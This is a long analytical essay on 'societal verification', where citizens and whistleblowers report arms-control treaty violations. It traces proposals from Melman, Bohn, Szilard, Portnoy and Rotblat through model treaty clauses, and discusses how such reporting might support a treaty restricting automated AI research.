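# Societal verification: citizens reporting treaty violations as a complement to arms control inspection

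## What arms inspectors cannot see and what citizens could add

Societal verification is the idea that a country's people can help check whether their government is keeping a disarmament treaty, mainly by reporting violations to an international body. Seymour Melman proposed the best-known early version in 1958, calling it "inspection by the people". In *Societal Verification* (1993), the physicist Joseph Rotblat defined the term more broadly, as any checking that draws on the whole community instead of on technical methods and teams of experts. He wanted it to supplement technical inspection, so the case for it depends on what inspection can and can't do.

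### How states check a treaty

Verification is everything that the parties to a treaty, or a body acting for them, do to find out whether the other parties are keeping it. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), the standard handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and VERTIC, a London centre specialising in verification, divides the work into gathering information, which specialists call monitoring, and judging whether a party has complied. A seismometer can record a tremor, but somebody still has to decide whether it was a mining blast or a nuclear test.

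States want verification because it may catch a violation while there is still time to respond, and because a compliant state can use it to show its good faith. It also deters cheating, and UNIDIR and VERTIC point out that it doesn't have to be perfect to do so, because a government that cheats can never be certain how long it will go unnoticed, and every further source of information adds to its doubt. Reports from citizens would be one such source.

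States insist on more verification when a hidden violation could do them more harm. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares two treaties. States held back from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades, until negotiators had solved the problem of verifying it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously.

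There are two main ways to gather information about treaty compliance. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other technical intelligence, which it can use to monitor another state without asking permission. On-site inspection sends people into the other state's territory. They may come from a rival government or from an inspectorate, the international body that a treaty charges with inspection. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes a scale of monitoring that runs from remote sensing to unlimited on-site inspection, the most intrusive form. Some treaties also provide for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site after a party requests one or credible information arrives.

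Inspectors rarely get as much access as they would like. Each party wants to look closely at the others, but UNIDIR and VERTIC note that a party can normally expect only as much access as it grants in return. The access a party grants to prove its compliance can also expose secrets unrelated to the treaty.

### Where inspecting objects leaves gaps

Satellites and inspectors look for physical evidence, such as missiles, silos, reactors or the traces of an explosion. This works well for things that are large and distinctive, but less well for much of what goes into making a weapon.

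Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, reassessed Melman's idea for a law journal while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on their strategic weapons. He worked with four stages of weapons development: research and development, testing, production and deployment. Outsiders can detect testing well, because its seismic and atmospheric signals travel great distances, and deployment, because it is very hard to hide from satellites. Research and production happen indoors, and Portnoy cites the argument that no conceivable amount of on-site inspection could cover every building able to house them, least of all in a state-run economy like the Soviet one.

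Small items are hard to verify even once they are deployed. The pressing case in 1971 was MIRV, a system that lets one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. A satellite photograph shows the missile but not the number of warheads inside it. An inspector can't count them from more than a few feet away either, and Portnoy doubted that the superpowers would let anyone so close to their critical weapons. Even that access might not have been enough, because crews could have changed the warheads before a visit. Inspectors would also have needed to be free to arrive unannounced anywhere in the country.

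Hidden stocks matter more as the permitted number falls. Rotblat thought the technical methods of his day were good enough to verify the reduction of nuclear arsenals to a few per cent of their size at the time. For non-nuclear weapons, he wrote, states generally accept verification that is 90 to 95 per cent effective, but a complete nuclear ban would demand much more. Ten concealed warheads make little difference between two countries that each have a thousand, but if all other warheads were gone, the country hiding them could use them for blackmail. Rotblat concluded that the margin of error would have to be almost zero, and he didn't expect technology alone to achieve that.

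Dual-use work, which can serve both peaceful and military ends, is also hard to inspect. An inspector may look at the right equipment and still not know whether anyone has broken the treaty, because the violation depends on what the equipment is for. The problem is most extreme in research, where a laboratory working on something forbidden may have the same benches and computers as its neighbour, and staff with the same degrees. Portnoy saw so much overlap between military and civilian science that he doubted the wisdom of banning all military research. A state that has stopped its forbidden work also has to prove a negative, and Harack and colleagues count that lopsided burden of proof among the basic difficulties of verification.

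### A secret programme needs people

The central claim of societal verification is that a government can disguise a building or bury a stockpile, but it needs people to design, build, run and guard what it hides, and any of them may talk. Rotblat applied this to nuclear weapons. Because keeping or rebuilding an arsenal takes many specialists and complex facilities, a government that tried it would run a considerable risk that its own citizens would expose it well before it gained anything from cheating.

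Portnoy added that citizens are likely to know most about research, development and production, the stages that satellites and inspectors are worst at monitoring. A small group might be able to test and deploy a weapon in a remote area, but research and development requires highly skilled staff at sophisticated facilities in key centres, and production requires many workers. Reports from these early stages give the other parties more time to react and make cheating less attractive. Conventional checks mostly count weapons, but an engineer can also tell an inspectorate that a weapon is being improved.

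One objection to societal verification is that people can work on a programme without knowing what it is. Earlier literature had argued that no government could keep every potential reporter out of the manufacturing process, because even the V-2, a fairly simple rocket, had over 80,000 parts and involved many workers. Portnoy questioned how many of those workers would have understood what they were contributing to. He thought the number might be particularly small in the Soviet Union, where even high officials learned only what they needed for their own work.

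How much citizens could add also depends on the size of the violation. Portnoy judged that if a treaty froze each superpower at over 1,000 nuclear delivery systems on land and 500 at sea, it was extremely unlikely that either could build enough extra weapons to tip the balance without many thousands of its citizens knowing. But under a treaty that abolished nuclear weapons altogether, a "small cabal" of scientists and politicians might assemble three or four warheads that fit in suitcases. This is a problem for Rotblat's proposal, because he wanted citizens to provide the assurance that inspectors could not under a total ban. The small programmes that inspectors are most likely to miss are also the ones the fewest people know about. Citizens would probably add most with medium-sized programmes that employ too many people for a government to trust them all but are hard to see from above.

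Neighbours and whistleblowers are both citizen reporters when they tell the inspectorate about a suspected violation in their own country, but they differ in what they know. Someone who lives near a site or delivers to it may notice new fences and heavy power lines without knowing what goes on inside. Such a report can help inspectors decide where to look, though it will seldom prove much. A whistleblower has learned of the violation from inside the organisation committing it, and can explain the purpose of dual-use equipment, which inspectors cannot determine from the equipment itself. The whistleblower also runs a greater risk, because an employer can work out who knew.

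Open-source analysts work from public material, such as commercial satellite images, building permits and job advertisements, and may never have been near the site they study. They can only find what has left a public trace, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends open-source analysis for detecting rule-breakers who make little effort to hide.

Writers draw these distinctions differently. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, count local residents as whistleblowers and list whistleblowing under national technical means, because a state can listen to informants without the other side's consent. Rotblat's discussion of whistle-blowing includes a register of scientists and technologists, though using it to see which colleagues had changed jobs or stopped publishing is closer to an analyst's work than to informing.

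### Portnoy's four conditions

Knowledge in somebody's head is of no use to an inspectorate until it arrives there and the inspectorate can do something with it. Portnoy broke this down into four conditions:

1. Enough people are willing to report violations.
2. They have a secure and readily available way to reach the authority that receives reports.
3. They are likely to learn of a violation, and they recognise it as one when they do.
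4. The authority can find out whether a report is true.

He expected willingness to be the hardest condition to establish, since the scheme asks people to inform on their own government. The reporting channel has to keep working even in a country whose rulers might want to block it. Recognizing a violation depends partly on education, because a technician who has never heard which processes or materials a treaty forbids can't report them, however willing he is.

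The fourth condition exists because reports can do damage. Some will come from honest people who are mistaken. Others may come from a government that wants to overwhelm the inspectorate with false alarms before or while it cheats. Portnoy also worried that a steady flow of ambiguous reports could set off one international crisis after another until the treaty collapsed. A report would therefore be a reason to investigate further, by checking it against satellite pictures, questioning the accused government or, if necessary, inspecting the site. He wanted states to rely on citizen reporting only lightly at first, as an auxiliary to conventional methods, and more heavily as they gained confidence in the procedure.

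All four conditions must hold at once, and the same person must meet the first three. Verification doesn't benefit from willing citizens who know nothing, however many there are, or from a well-placed engineer who keeps quiet. The scheme is therefore more fragile than its appeal to a whole population suggests, although a single person in the right place could be enough. The following sections discuss each condition and the legal duty to report, which Rotblat and others hoped would strengthen the first.

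### Why the question arises for AI

Automated AI research means using AI systems to design, train and improve AI systems. A treaty to restrict it would run into most of the gaps described above. Harack and colleagues observe that one state has no reliable way to learn in detail what another is computing. They are fairly hopeful that states could verify rules for data centres after a few years of serious effort, because chips are physical and so easier to control than data or algorithms. Research is harder to verify. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, data centres and chips are the only input with a notable physical footprint, and AI research needs relatively few chips. An inspector might be looking for a fairly small group of people at ordinary computers, whose work looks from the outside like permitted work. Proposals in the field therefore turn to insiders. *An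 International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, describes individuals as a key source of information and would allow challenge inspections based on credible information. But Wasil and colleagues list keeping the organisation small as a way to evade whistleblowers, and automation could make that easier by replacing some of the people who might have talked.

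No treaty restricts automated AI research, as far as news reports up to early December 2026 show, and governments have got no further than talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the US and China would open regular discussions. In November the US Treasury secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. United Nations talks that ended on 21 November concerned autonomous weapons rather than research, and countries agreed to two more years of discussion without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations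 agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

The closest thing to a limit on automated research is a rule one company set for itself. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November the AI developer Anthropic announced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants governments to coordinate globally, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports his view that any agreement with an authoritarian government must deal with the risk of secret non-compliance. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, called for a global agreement but left open whether companies, governments or an independent body would monitor compliance.

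## The 1958 proposal for "inspection by the people"

The study that gave "inspection by the people" its name began at Columbia University in January 1957, and most of it is about machinery. In *Inspection for Disarmament*, Melman (1958) asked whether an inspection system could make a disarmament treaty extremely difficult to evade. He assumed that governments wanted such a treaty and would sign it once they believed they could monitor it. The treaty would stop the production of all major weapons, a scope he chose because it would put inspection under severe strain. Melman, an industrial engineer, collected eighteen papers from specialists on subjects ranging from aerial photography to rocket fuel. He also set up three "evasion teams" to look for ways to beat the inspectors.

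The contributors used only public information. Melman thought this made his conclusions cautious, because engineers with full access might have found more points at which to catch a violator, but he admitted that they might also have found ways to evade the checks he had identified. He used the United States as his model and assumed that every other party would accept the same inspection. The size and intricacy of American industry made the country a demanding test for factory inspection, but it was a much easier place to ask citizens for reports. Melman noted that the Soviet Union published no comparable industrial data and had long taught people to keep information secret. He conceded that inspectors there might get almost no help from the public.

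The papers on physical inspection had mixed results. A network of monitoring stations could detect nuclear explosions and high-altitude missile tests. Only a few plants could make the gyroscopes that long-range missiles needed, which had some parts accurate to millionths of an inch. But the missiles' electronics could come from a well-stocked radio shop and their fuel from common chemicals, and the expert on aerial photography compared finding an underground launch site to spotting manhole covers from 50,000 feet. Nobody had a reliable way to check how many weapons a country had made before inspection began. Melman's estimates for the United States add up to roughly 15,000 to 31,000 field staff, and he expected gaps even with that many. Papers on secret arms production in Weimar Germany and British-ruled Palestine convinced him that a government with popular support could hide a great deal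 from inspectors who examined only physical evidence, so he turned to the people who did the weapons work.

### The labour behind a secret missile force

Melman estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger land areas, even if only half of them reached their targets. To find out how many workers a secret programme of that size would need, he worked backwards from the price:

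- An intercontinental missile cost about $2,000,000 to make in quantity. At about $5 for an hour of labour, overheads included, that came to 400,000 man-hours.
- At 2,000 working hours a year, 400,000 man-hours is 200 man-years per missile.
- For 200 to 400 missiles, the total is 40,000 to 80,000 man-years.

Melman thought an evader would have about two years to finish the job, which implies 20,000 to 40,000 people working full time throughout. They would come from almost every skilled industrial, technical and scientific occupation. He argued that a single defector among so many people would be enough to reveal that the programme existed.

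Melman offered the figure of 40,000 man-years as an order of magnitude. It is too low in that it leaves out research, new factories and warheads. But dividing the whole price by a wage also counts the labour that went into raw materials, bought-in components and electricity, so the total includes steelworkers and power-station engineers even if they had never heard of the missile. The figure is therefore good evidence that nobody could build such a force in a few workshops, but much weaker evidence about how many people could report it.

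Melman knew that firms routinely kept workers from learning what a part was for, and that the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, had done the same on a large scale. His suggested remedies included having every government give the inspectorate a list of the places where it considered the work confidential, for whatever reason, and teaching the public what to look for.

### How citizens and inspectors would communicate

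Melman wanted the treaty to make reporting a duty for the citizens of every participating country. So that the inspectorate could reach them, the treaty would guarantee it a minimum of radio and television time and newspaper space. Its staff could also take part in the work of local universities. Its main message would be that the treaty protected mankind from mutual extermination, and that anyone who broke it was committing a crime against humanity. Melman hoped people would develop a loyalty that crossed national borders, which would weaken the patriotic appeals that a secret programme would depend on.

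The inspectorate would also publish the signs of secret weapons work, such as the use of certain processes and machines, or the production of components to unusual tolerances or for unusual temperatures. A machinist who didn't know what he was making might still recognise a part from the published description. Melman also wanted people to look out for weapons parts coming from college workshops, for disguised research laboratories and for certain kinds of accident.

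People would send their reports by ordinary post to a well-publicised address in the capital. To check that the post was reliable, the inspectorate would send itself a constant stream of test letters and packages from all over the country. If one failed to arrive, or arrived with signs of tampering, the inspectorate would know somebody was interfering. Melman suggested using the chemistry of inks, papers and adhesives to design suitable envelopes. The method works only if censors cannot tell a test letter from a real one.

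The inspectorate would automatically protect anyone who reported secret production. It could arrange temporary security where the person lived or help them move to another country. Melman left most of the legal design to lawyers, though he thought courts outside the national systems might have to deal with violators. The inspectors would need unrestricted access to places and people to follow up what they heard.

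In each of the six countries the study polled, at least half the respondents said they would report a secret weapons programme. Melman didn't expect all of them to do so, but he thought that even half of them would be a massive obstacle to secret rearmament.

### What the evasion teams found

The three evasion teams worked independently from the same instructions. They included no military men or government officials, and Melman warned that full-time professionals had probably devised better plans. The teams thought it would be extremely difficult to produce intricate weapons secretly, even with ingenious methods. Team B preferred to hide existing weapons while disarmament was taking effect, and Melman agreed that this method was the most likely to succeed. Team B also suggested fixing missiles under water, and found that as few as six men could operate some deadly weapons systems.

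This weakens the argument from numbers considerably. The figure of 40,000 man-years applies to a government that starts building after it has signed. If a government hides missiles it already has, the factory workers built them when the work was legal and have no violation to report. Only the people who move, conceal and look after the missiles know about the violation. There may be very few of them, and many may be soldiers under military discipline. Former factory workers might be able to tell inspectors how many missiles they had made, for comparison with the declared stock, but they wouldn't know where the missing ones were.

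Melman replied that six men might fire a weapon but couldn't carry out a military campaign, which would need the help of at least part of the population. That argument applies better to a government planning a conquest than to one that only wants to threaten its neighbours. Elsewhere in the report he made a more practical suggestion, that early agreements might control new production while allowing countries to keep and register the arms they already had. Such a treaty would forbid only activities that required a large workforce, which are the ones citizens could most usefully report, but it would leave existing weapons in place.

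### Bohn's "psychological inspection"

Lewis Bohn independently had a similar idea at RAND, the American defence research organisation. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes a method of looking for violations "in people, not in places". The method would focus on people at various levels who knew about a violation. RAND's summary calls the approach promising because it could apply to many kinds of restricted activity and, like Melman, presents it as a supplement to physical inspection.

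Melman argued from the huge workforce that missiles require, while Bohn argued from what people knew. Bohn's approach could therefore also cover a violation that needed little labour, provided that somebody involved understood what was going on, but it lacked Melman's assurance of thousands of possible witnesses.

In a 1961 book chapter that Portnoy discusses, Bohn proposed telephone offices throughout the participating countries, so that people could report anonymously even if their government was tapping the lines. He thought people would be most willing to report if they saw the treaty as good for themselves and their country, although he also suggested making it a crime not to report. He recognised the problem of false reports, but according to Portnoy neither he nor the other early advocates tried to solve it.

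### Szilard's rewards and hidden bombs

The most inventive version came from Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked with Enrico Fermi on the first nuclear chain reaction. He presented it twice in 1961, in his short story "The Voice of the Dolphins" and in a serious paper for a Vermont meeting of Pugwash, an international group of scientists concerned with disarmament. *Listening to the Dolphins* (Holaday, 2018) describes the story as an imagined history of the world written in 1990.

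Szilard's *On Disarmament* (1961) argued that negotiators were approaching inspection in the wrong way. No treaty could provide for every evasion, and even an unlimited number of foreign inspectors wouldn't find bombs that the Soviet government wanted to hide. But any great power could leave the treaty if it suspected the others of cheating. A government that wanted to keep the treaty in force would therefore have to find its own way to convince the others that it was honest, and its citizens could help.

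In the United States, the president would explain the treaty on television and radio and in the newspapers. He would say that any secret violation must be the work of overzealous officials, and that Americans had a patriotic duty to report it to an International Control Commission. Anyone who revealed a major violation would receive $1 million tax-free and could take it abroad. Szilard meant this for a late stage of disarmament, when countries would have no military secrets left for an informant to give away.

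The story adds protections for Soviet informants. The commission has offices in every Soviet city, where an informant can bring his family, make a statement and leave the country. If he prefers to stay, he reports to the commission every six months to show that nobody has arrested or shot him, and collects part of his reward each time. Arresting or shooting an informant is itself a treaty violation, and whoever reports it also receives $1 million.

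The scheme works best if the government wants to expose violations. Portnoy found it hard to imagine how anyone would deliver the reward or protect an informant's right to travel if the government were hostile. Blaming violations on overzealous officials also leaves out the case in which the leadership orders them. Szilard saw part of this problem, since he thought Soviet citizens might not believe that any agency would act against the government's orders. He also expected Americans to lose interest if they kept looking for bombs and never found any.

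He therefore proposed a game. The American government would appoint committees of three to seven people, and each committee would hide a bomb or rocket. Members could lie, cheat and threaten to keep the secret, and would earn a yearly bonus equal to their salary for as long as they kept it. They would write down how they had hidden the weapon, and the government would deposit the account with the commission in a sealed, numbered envelope, among similar envelopes that contained only blank paper. When citizens found a weapon, they would earn a substantial reward, and the government would identify the matching envelope to prove that the weapon belonged to the game.

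Other countries could open a random sample of the envelopes to estimate how many weapons were still hidden. For example, if the government had deposited 200 envelopes and citizens had found 75 weapons, 125 envelopes would remain unopened. If 10 out of a sample of 50 contained an account of a hidden weapon, then about a fifth of the 125 would, so around 25 weapons would still be hidden and citizens would have found about three-quarters of the total. Szilard argued that if repeated checks showed that weapons rarely stayed hidden for more than a year or two, other nations needn't fear that an agency would risk hiding any outside the game.

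The game directly addresses the kind of small conspiracy that worried Melman's evasion teams by measuring how long a few people can keep a weapon hidden. A person who found a bomb also couldn't be sure whether it was part of the game, so reporting it would feel less disloyal. But the results would apply to real cheating only if a government hid illegal bombs no better than the ones in the game. Szilard assumed it could do no better, but it might save its most trusted people and best hiding places for the illegal bombs.

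Szilard also wanted professionals to do some of the searching. The United States might allow other governments to employ American citizens as undercover inspectors, who would be immune from arrest. To make sure they weren't engaged in subversion, the commission would reveal a few of their names each year, chosen at random, for the FBI to watch.

### Why interest faded in the 1960s

Portnoy wrote that the idea caused a considerable stir when it first appeared, but that politicians and academics then almost completely ignored it. He didn't explain why they ignored it. He found no hint of it in *Arms Control Agreements*, a 1968 book that tried to examine every verification procedure negotiators had discussed since the Second World War.

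Melman and Szilard had designed their schemes for sweeping disarmament, which governments couldn't agree on. *Arms Inspection* describes inspection as the central issue that had divided the great powers since 1945. According to *Arms Control Agreements*, the great powers turned to partial measures after comprehensive plans to control atomic energy failed. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and a state could check for tests from a great distance. Melman had recommended starting with test bans because monitoring them avoided the politically sensitive inspections needed to control production.

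Satellites made it even easier to do without citizens' reports. In 1958 Melman's expert on aerial inspection had predicted that such inspection would have almost no value once intercontinental missiles entered service, but by 1971 Portnoy wrote that hiding deployment from satellites was virtually impossible. As long as governments limited only what they could observe from outside, they had little need for reports from each other's citizens. They also had a strong reason to avoid such reports. The most persistent criticism Portnoy found was that no major power would let its citizens decide for themselves when to be disloyal.

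### Portnoy's proposal for multiple warheads

MIRV, the multiple-warhead system that satellites couldn't check, gave Portnoy a reason to revive the idea. He thought it might be the most destabilising nuclear weapon yet. It multiplied warheads without adding launchers, so one side might come to think it could destroy the other's forces in a first strike. The United States had begun deploying it. The Soviet Union was still testing its own version and, by the estimates Portnoy used, was several months from being able to deploy it with confidence.

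Portnoy thought a ban on both testing and deployment might still work. Each side could detect the other's tests from outside, and without further tests the Soviet Union couldn't rely on its system enough to deploy it. Continued American deployment would show up in congressional debates, budget requests, contracts and the press. But neither government seemed to trust its intelligence about the other enough to sign such a ban. He hoped reports from citizens would give them the extra assurance they needed.

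His plan required much less of governments than the earlier ones, which he thought intruded on national sovereignty more than necessary. It would operate within the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the negotiations then under way between the superpowers. Newspapers in both countries would periodically publish the agreement, and a small subcommittee of the talks would promote it to the public, although either government could veto its messages. Each government would post test letters inside the other country. Staff borrowed from the United Nations would receive and sort the mail. Each government would then check reports about the other against its own intelligence, and raise them at the talks if necessary.

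Governments might have found Portnoy's plan easier to accept, but it gave reporters very little protection. It offered no reward or right to emigrate, which Portnoy doubted anyone could guarantee against a hostile government. Reporters would use the post instead of Szilard's walk-in offices, which Portnoy considered a needless intrusion on sovereignty. He suggested informal spot checks to discourage governments from suppressing reporters. Still, a Soviet technician would have had to send a letter knowing it would reach the American government, while living in a country that severely punished people for revealing security secrets.

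Portnoy didn't want either side to depend on such letters. The test ban would be the main assurance of Soviet compliance, and the openness of American society would be the main assurance of American compliance. Citizen reports would have added most in the Soviet Union, where outsiders had no press or congressional debates to consult, but reporting was also most dangerous there.

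## Making it a legal duty to report, from Clark and Sohn to Rotblat

Portnoy's letter-writers would probably have broken the law in either superpower, because American secrecy laws also carried severe penalties. Portnoy pointed out that even if governments repealed such laws, they could still punish an informant less formally, and his neighbours could shun him. Several other writers wanted the law to require citizens to disclose treaty violations.

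### Four drafts of a reporting clause

In *World Peace Through World Law* (second edition, 1960), the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn included a duty to report in a proposed revision of the United Nations Charter. Rotblat quotes their two clauses on the subject and a 1961 passage in which Lewis Bohn, the RAND analyst behind "psychological inspection", asked for criminal penalties as well.

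The most detailed version is the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention. Groups of lawyers, doctors, engineers and scientists began drafting it in 1996 to show that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons was feasible. Weiss (2011), one of the drafters, recalls in *Taking the Law Seriously* that some of them played sceptics so that the group wouldn't discuss only ideal outcomes. He calls citizen reporting a novel contribution to disarmament practice. Costa Rica had the United Nations circulate the draft in 1997, and the revised text of 2007 is an annex to the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 2007* (2008). By Weiss's count, 124 governments voted in 2009 for negotiations on a convention of this kind, though that didn't commit them to the reporting clause.

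The most recent of the four, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its provisions on whistleblowers are in *Article X*.

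| | Clark and Sohn | Bohn | Model Convention (2007) | *Article X* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Any person with information | Anyone subject to the new national laws | All persons, including companies | Nobody |
| What they report | Violations of the disarmament rules or of laws made under them | Any information about a violation | Any violation | Actual, attempted or planned violations, and other activities that seriously risk human extinction |
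| Who receives it | A UN Inspection Service | The international control agency | The treaty's own Agency | The treaty's agency or a member government |
| What national law must do | Impose no penalty on informants | Make violations and concealment crimes | Punish violators and protect reporters | Ban retaliation and cancel non-disclosure terms |
| Safety of the reporter | Asylum, including for family | Anonymous telephone reports | Immunity, job protection, asylum | Secret identity, asylum, travel documents |
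| Reward | Yes, under later regulations | Yes | Possible, but not all drafters agreed | "Incentives", with no details |
| Penalty for silence | None in the clauses Rotblat quotes | Criminal punishment | None among the listed crimes | None |

Under the Model Convention, the duty to report takes precedence over any secrecy obligation in national security laws or employment contracts. Without that rule, an engineer would be legally required both to report a violation and to keep it secret, and could be imprisoned for reporting it. Article X cancels contract terms that limit disclosure and forbids governments to imprison or prosecute whistleblowers in retaliation, but it has no rule overriding secrecy laws. A government could argue that prosecuting a whistleblower under those laws was ordinary enforcement rather than retaliation.

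The Model Convention requires people to report "any violations" and protects those who report a suspected one. This helps cautious reporters, who will seldom be certain, but leaves unclear how sure someone must be before the duty begins. The drafters also disagreed about whether immunity from prosecution should depend on good faith.

Only Bohn would have punished people for failing to report violations. The Model Convention makes it a crime to take part in forbidden work or to help anyone else do so, and governments would have to prosecute these crimes, but it doesn't make failing to report a crime. A guard who helped to conceal a warhead could go to prison, but a neighbour who merely knew about it would face no penalty for neglecting the duty to report it.

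Bohn also proposed that governments be required to publicise the new laws, and that failure to do so count as a major violation of the treaty. This is useful because a government can easily pass a law and let nobody hear of it. Other countries can check whether the law appears in the newspapers, though not whether a factory manager has told his staff about it.

Asylum only helps people who can leave their country. The Model Convention would oblige all other member states to admit an endangered reporter, and if a national decision went against him because of his report, he could appeal to the Agency, whose ruling would be final. But its articles on persons don't provide for getting him across the border. Under Article X, governments would supply safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate secure transit for whistleblowers and their families. Whistleblowers would still need their own government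 to let them leave, although mistreating them would itself violate the treaty.

Article X contains no duty to report. In MIRI's articles on AI training, chips and research, the duties to report fall on governments. A government would have to tell the agency about medium-sized training runs before they started, any forbidden run it discovered, and the location of its large groups of AI chips. It would probably have to require companies to give it this information, so the treaty could indirectly create domestic reporting duties. But a researcher who learned of a secret project would have no duty to tell the international agency. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's governance team lists mandatory reporting and whistleblowers as separate ways to locate existing chips, which suggests the team expects compulsory declarations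 from owners but only voluntary tips from insiders.

### Rotblat's right and civic duty

Rotblat returned to the idea in 1992 and named it "societal verification", according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton workshop. He expected inspection technology to improve, particularly if weapon designers worked on it, but not enough to satisfy national security officials under a complete nuclear ban.

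Rotblat wanted reporting to be both a right and a civic duty. Each country would write this into its national law, and an explicit clause in the treaty would make those laws easier to pass. He was less keen on rewards than Szilard was, because he thought people should report out of moral obligation and that paying them more than their expenses might encourage false reports.

One objection to a treaty that dictates national laws is that it infringes sovereignty. Rotblat replied that every treaty gives up some sovereignty, and that even the British House of Commons had accepted that European Community law took precedence over its own. The example is weaker today, because Britain has since left the European Union. A state that can leave a treaty can also repeal the duty to report, perhaps just when it has something to hide. Weiss notes that the Model Convention wouldn't permit withdrawal, but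 a government that was already cheating might withdraw anyway.

Rotblat thought the laws would be easier to pass than people feared, since they would only support a promise the government had already made on its citizens' behalf. He suggested testing this by putting a reporting clause into every new treaty. Negotiators had a chance to do so with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since 22 January 2021, according to UNODA's *Treaty overview*. According to the Princeton report, a "Rotblat clause" on societal verification and the protection of reporters was proposed, but the negotiators didn't agree to it. No nuclear-armed state had taken part in the negotiations, and it is hard to see why one would accept a clause that even states without nuclear weapons didn't agree to.

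Rotblat also wanted scientists and engineers to watch over their own professions. They would set up organisations to run his register of experts, which would show job changes and gaps in publication. Other warning signs would be a new university project without proper justification, more young recruits than a project's stated purpose required, or bulk purchases of certain equipment. He expected this monitoring to become easier once governments had closed or converted weapons laboratories such as Livermore in the United States and Chelyabinsk in Russia. With military secrecy gone from science, people would know roughly what their colleagues were doing, and the leaders of a secret project would find it hard to disappear unnoticed.

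Such a register would also flag many innocent people. A scientist may stop publishing because he has joined a company, fallen ill or run out of ideas. Rotblat thought scientists could keep the register without appearing to spy on each other, but that depends on who uses it. MIRI's draft gives a similar job to the inspectorate, which could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics and monitor their employment and whereabouts. An official body could do this more thoroughly than volunteers, but researchers might be less willing to confide in one that was tracking them.

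### Loyalty to mankind

Rotblat knew that a change in the law wouldn't by itself make people comfortable about informing. Children don't tell on their brothers and sisters, and trade unionists ostracise colleagues who expose unfair practices. These codes against informing hold groups together, he wrote, but bullies take advantage of them because they know their victims will keep quiet. Nations enforce the same code through criminal law.

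Rotblat answered that people's loyalties had expanded to larger groups before. People belong to a family, a profession and a nation at the same time, and they accept that the larger group comes first because it gives all its members more security. Because nuclear weapons threaten the whole species, he thought people now needed to be loyal to mankind as well as to their nation. Reporting a hidden weapon would then be an ordinary way to show concern for everyone, including one's compatriots. He expected scientists to lead the way because their work already crosses borders.

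This argument is weakest where it links loyalty to security. A nation offers its members police, courts and an army, but mankind has nothing comparable, so an informant who puts mankind first may lose his nation's protection and get little in return. Rotblat partly recognised this, because he made his scheme conditional on a stronger United Nations that could enforce the treaty independently. People might develop the loyalty he hoped for once such a body had shown it could protect them, but his scheme needs informants from the start.

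Rotblat's own career also shows how easily scientists can put their country first. In *A Nuclear Weapon Free World*, a pamphlet for the trade-union branch of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, he recalls that he and others began work on the atomic bomb because they believed they needed it to deter Hitler from using one. He later hoped that scientists, as an international profession, would lead the way, but a scientist in a future secret programme might believe much the same about another country.

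### What a duty adds to a right

The strongest practical argument for a duty to report is that it gives the reporter a defence against a charge of treason, but a right to report would give the same defence. Rotblat thought that telling an international body about a secret weapon would cease to be a crime and become part of the law of the land. A law that permits an engineer to write to the inspectorate, and forbids anyone to prosecute him for it, would protect him without requiring him to write.

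The duty makes more difference outside court. An engineer who had to report can tell his colleagues that the law left him no choice, while one who only had a right to report must explain why he used it. The duty also means that a manager who tells staff to keep a violation secret is telling them to break the law, and some will ask for the instruction in writing. Portnoy expected public campaigns for reporting to damage morale inside a cheating government and leave its officials unsure what the real policy was. A legal duty should add to that confusion, even if nobody reports anything.

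Portnoy nevertheless doubted that a law against silence would produce enough cooperation. He argued that people who face contradictory government policies can be expected to do nothing, especially if changed circumstances seem to justify the violation. The published law requires an engineer to report, while his employer and the security service make it clear that he had better not. While the programme stays secret, he risks punishment only if he talks, because the government that runs it also controls the prosecutors and can't try him for failing to reveal the programme without revealing it.

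A government could therefore accept the duty without giving up much. In September 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would agree to turn the whole population into an inspection force that reported to an international agency. Khrushchev said he was ready to sign such a proposal at any time. Portnoy quotes this as a sign that governments might be more open to the idea than critics assumed, but Khrushchev may also have said it because he didn't expect the law to bind him. Portnoy also cites a study of Soviet law which found that the Communist Party's internal discipline stood above the law of the state.

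A duty to report would probably be most useful when the leadership wanted to comply with the treaty and an agency or company was cheating without its knowledge, because prosecutors would then be on the reporter's side. It could also matter if officials thought the government might soon lose power, because a later government could prosecute people for their silence. If the leadership had ordered the violation and felt secure, a duty would add little to a right to report, and the reporter's safety would depend mainly on whether he could get out of the country.

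### Witnesses who took part

The people who know most about a secret programme are usually working on it, so reporting it may incriminate them. Under Bohn's proposal, an engineer who had spent a month on a forbidden missile before realising what it was would have to either confess to that work or commit a second crime by not reporting it. Someone who had been involved for years would have even more reason to keep quiet.

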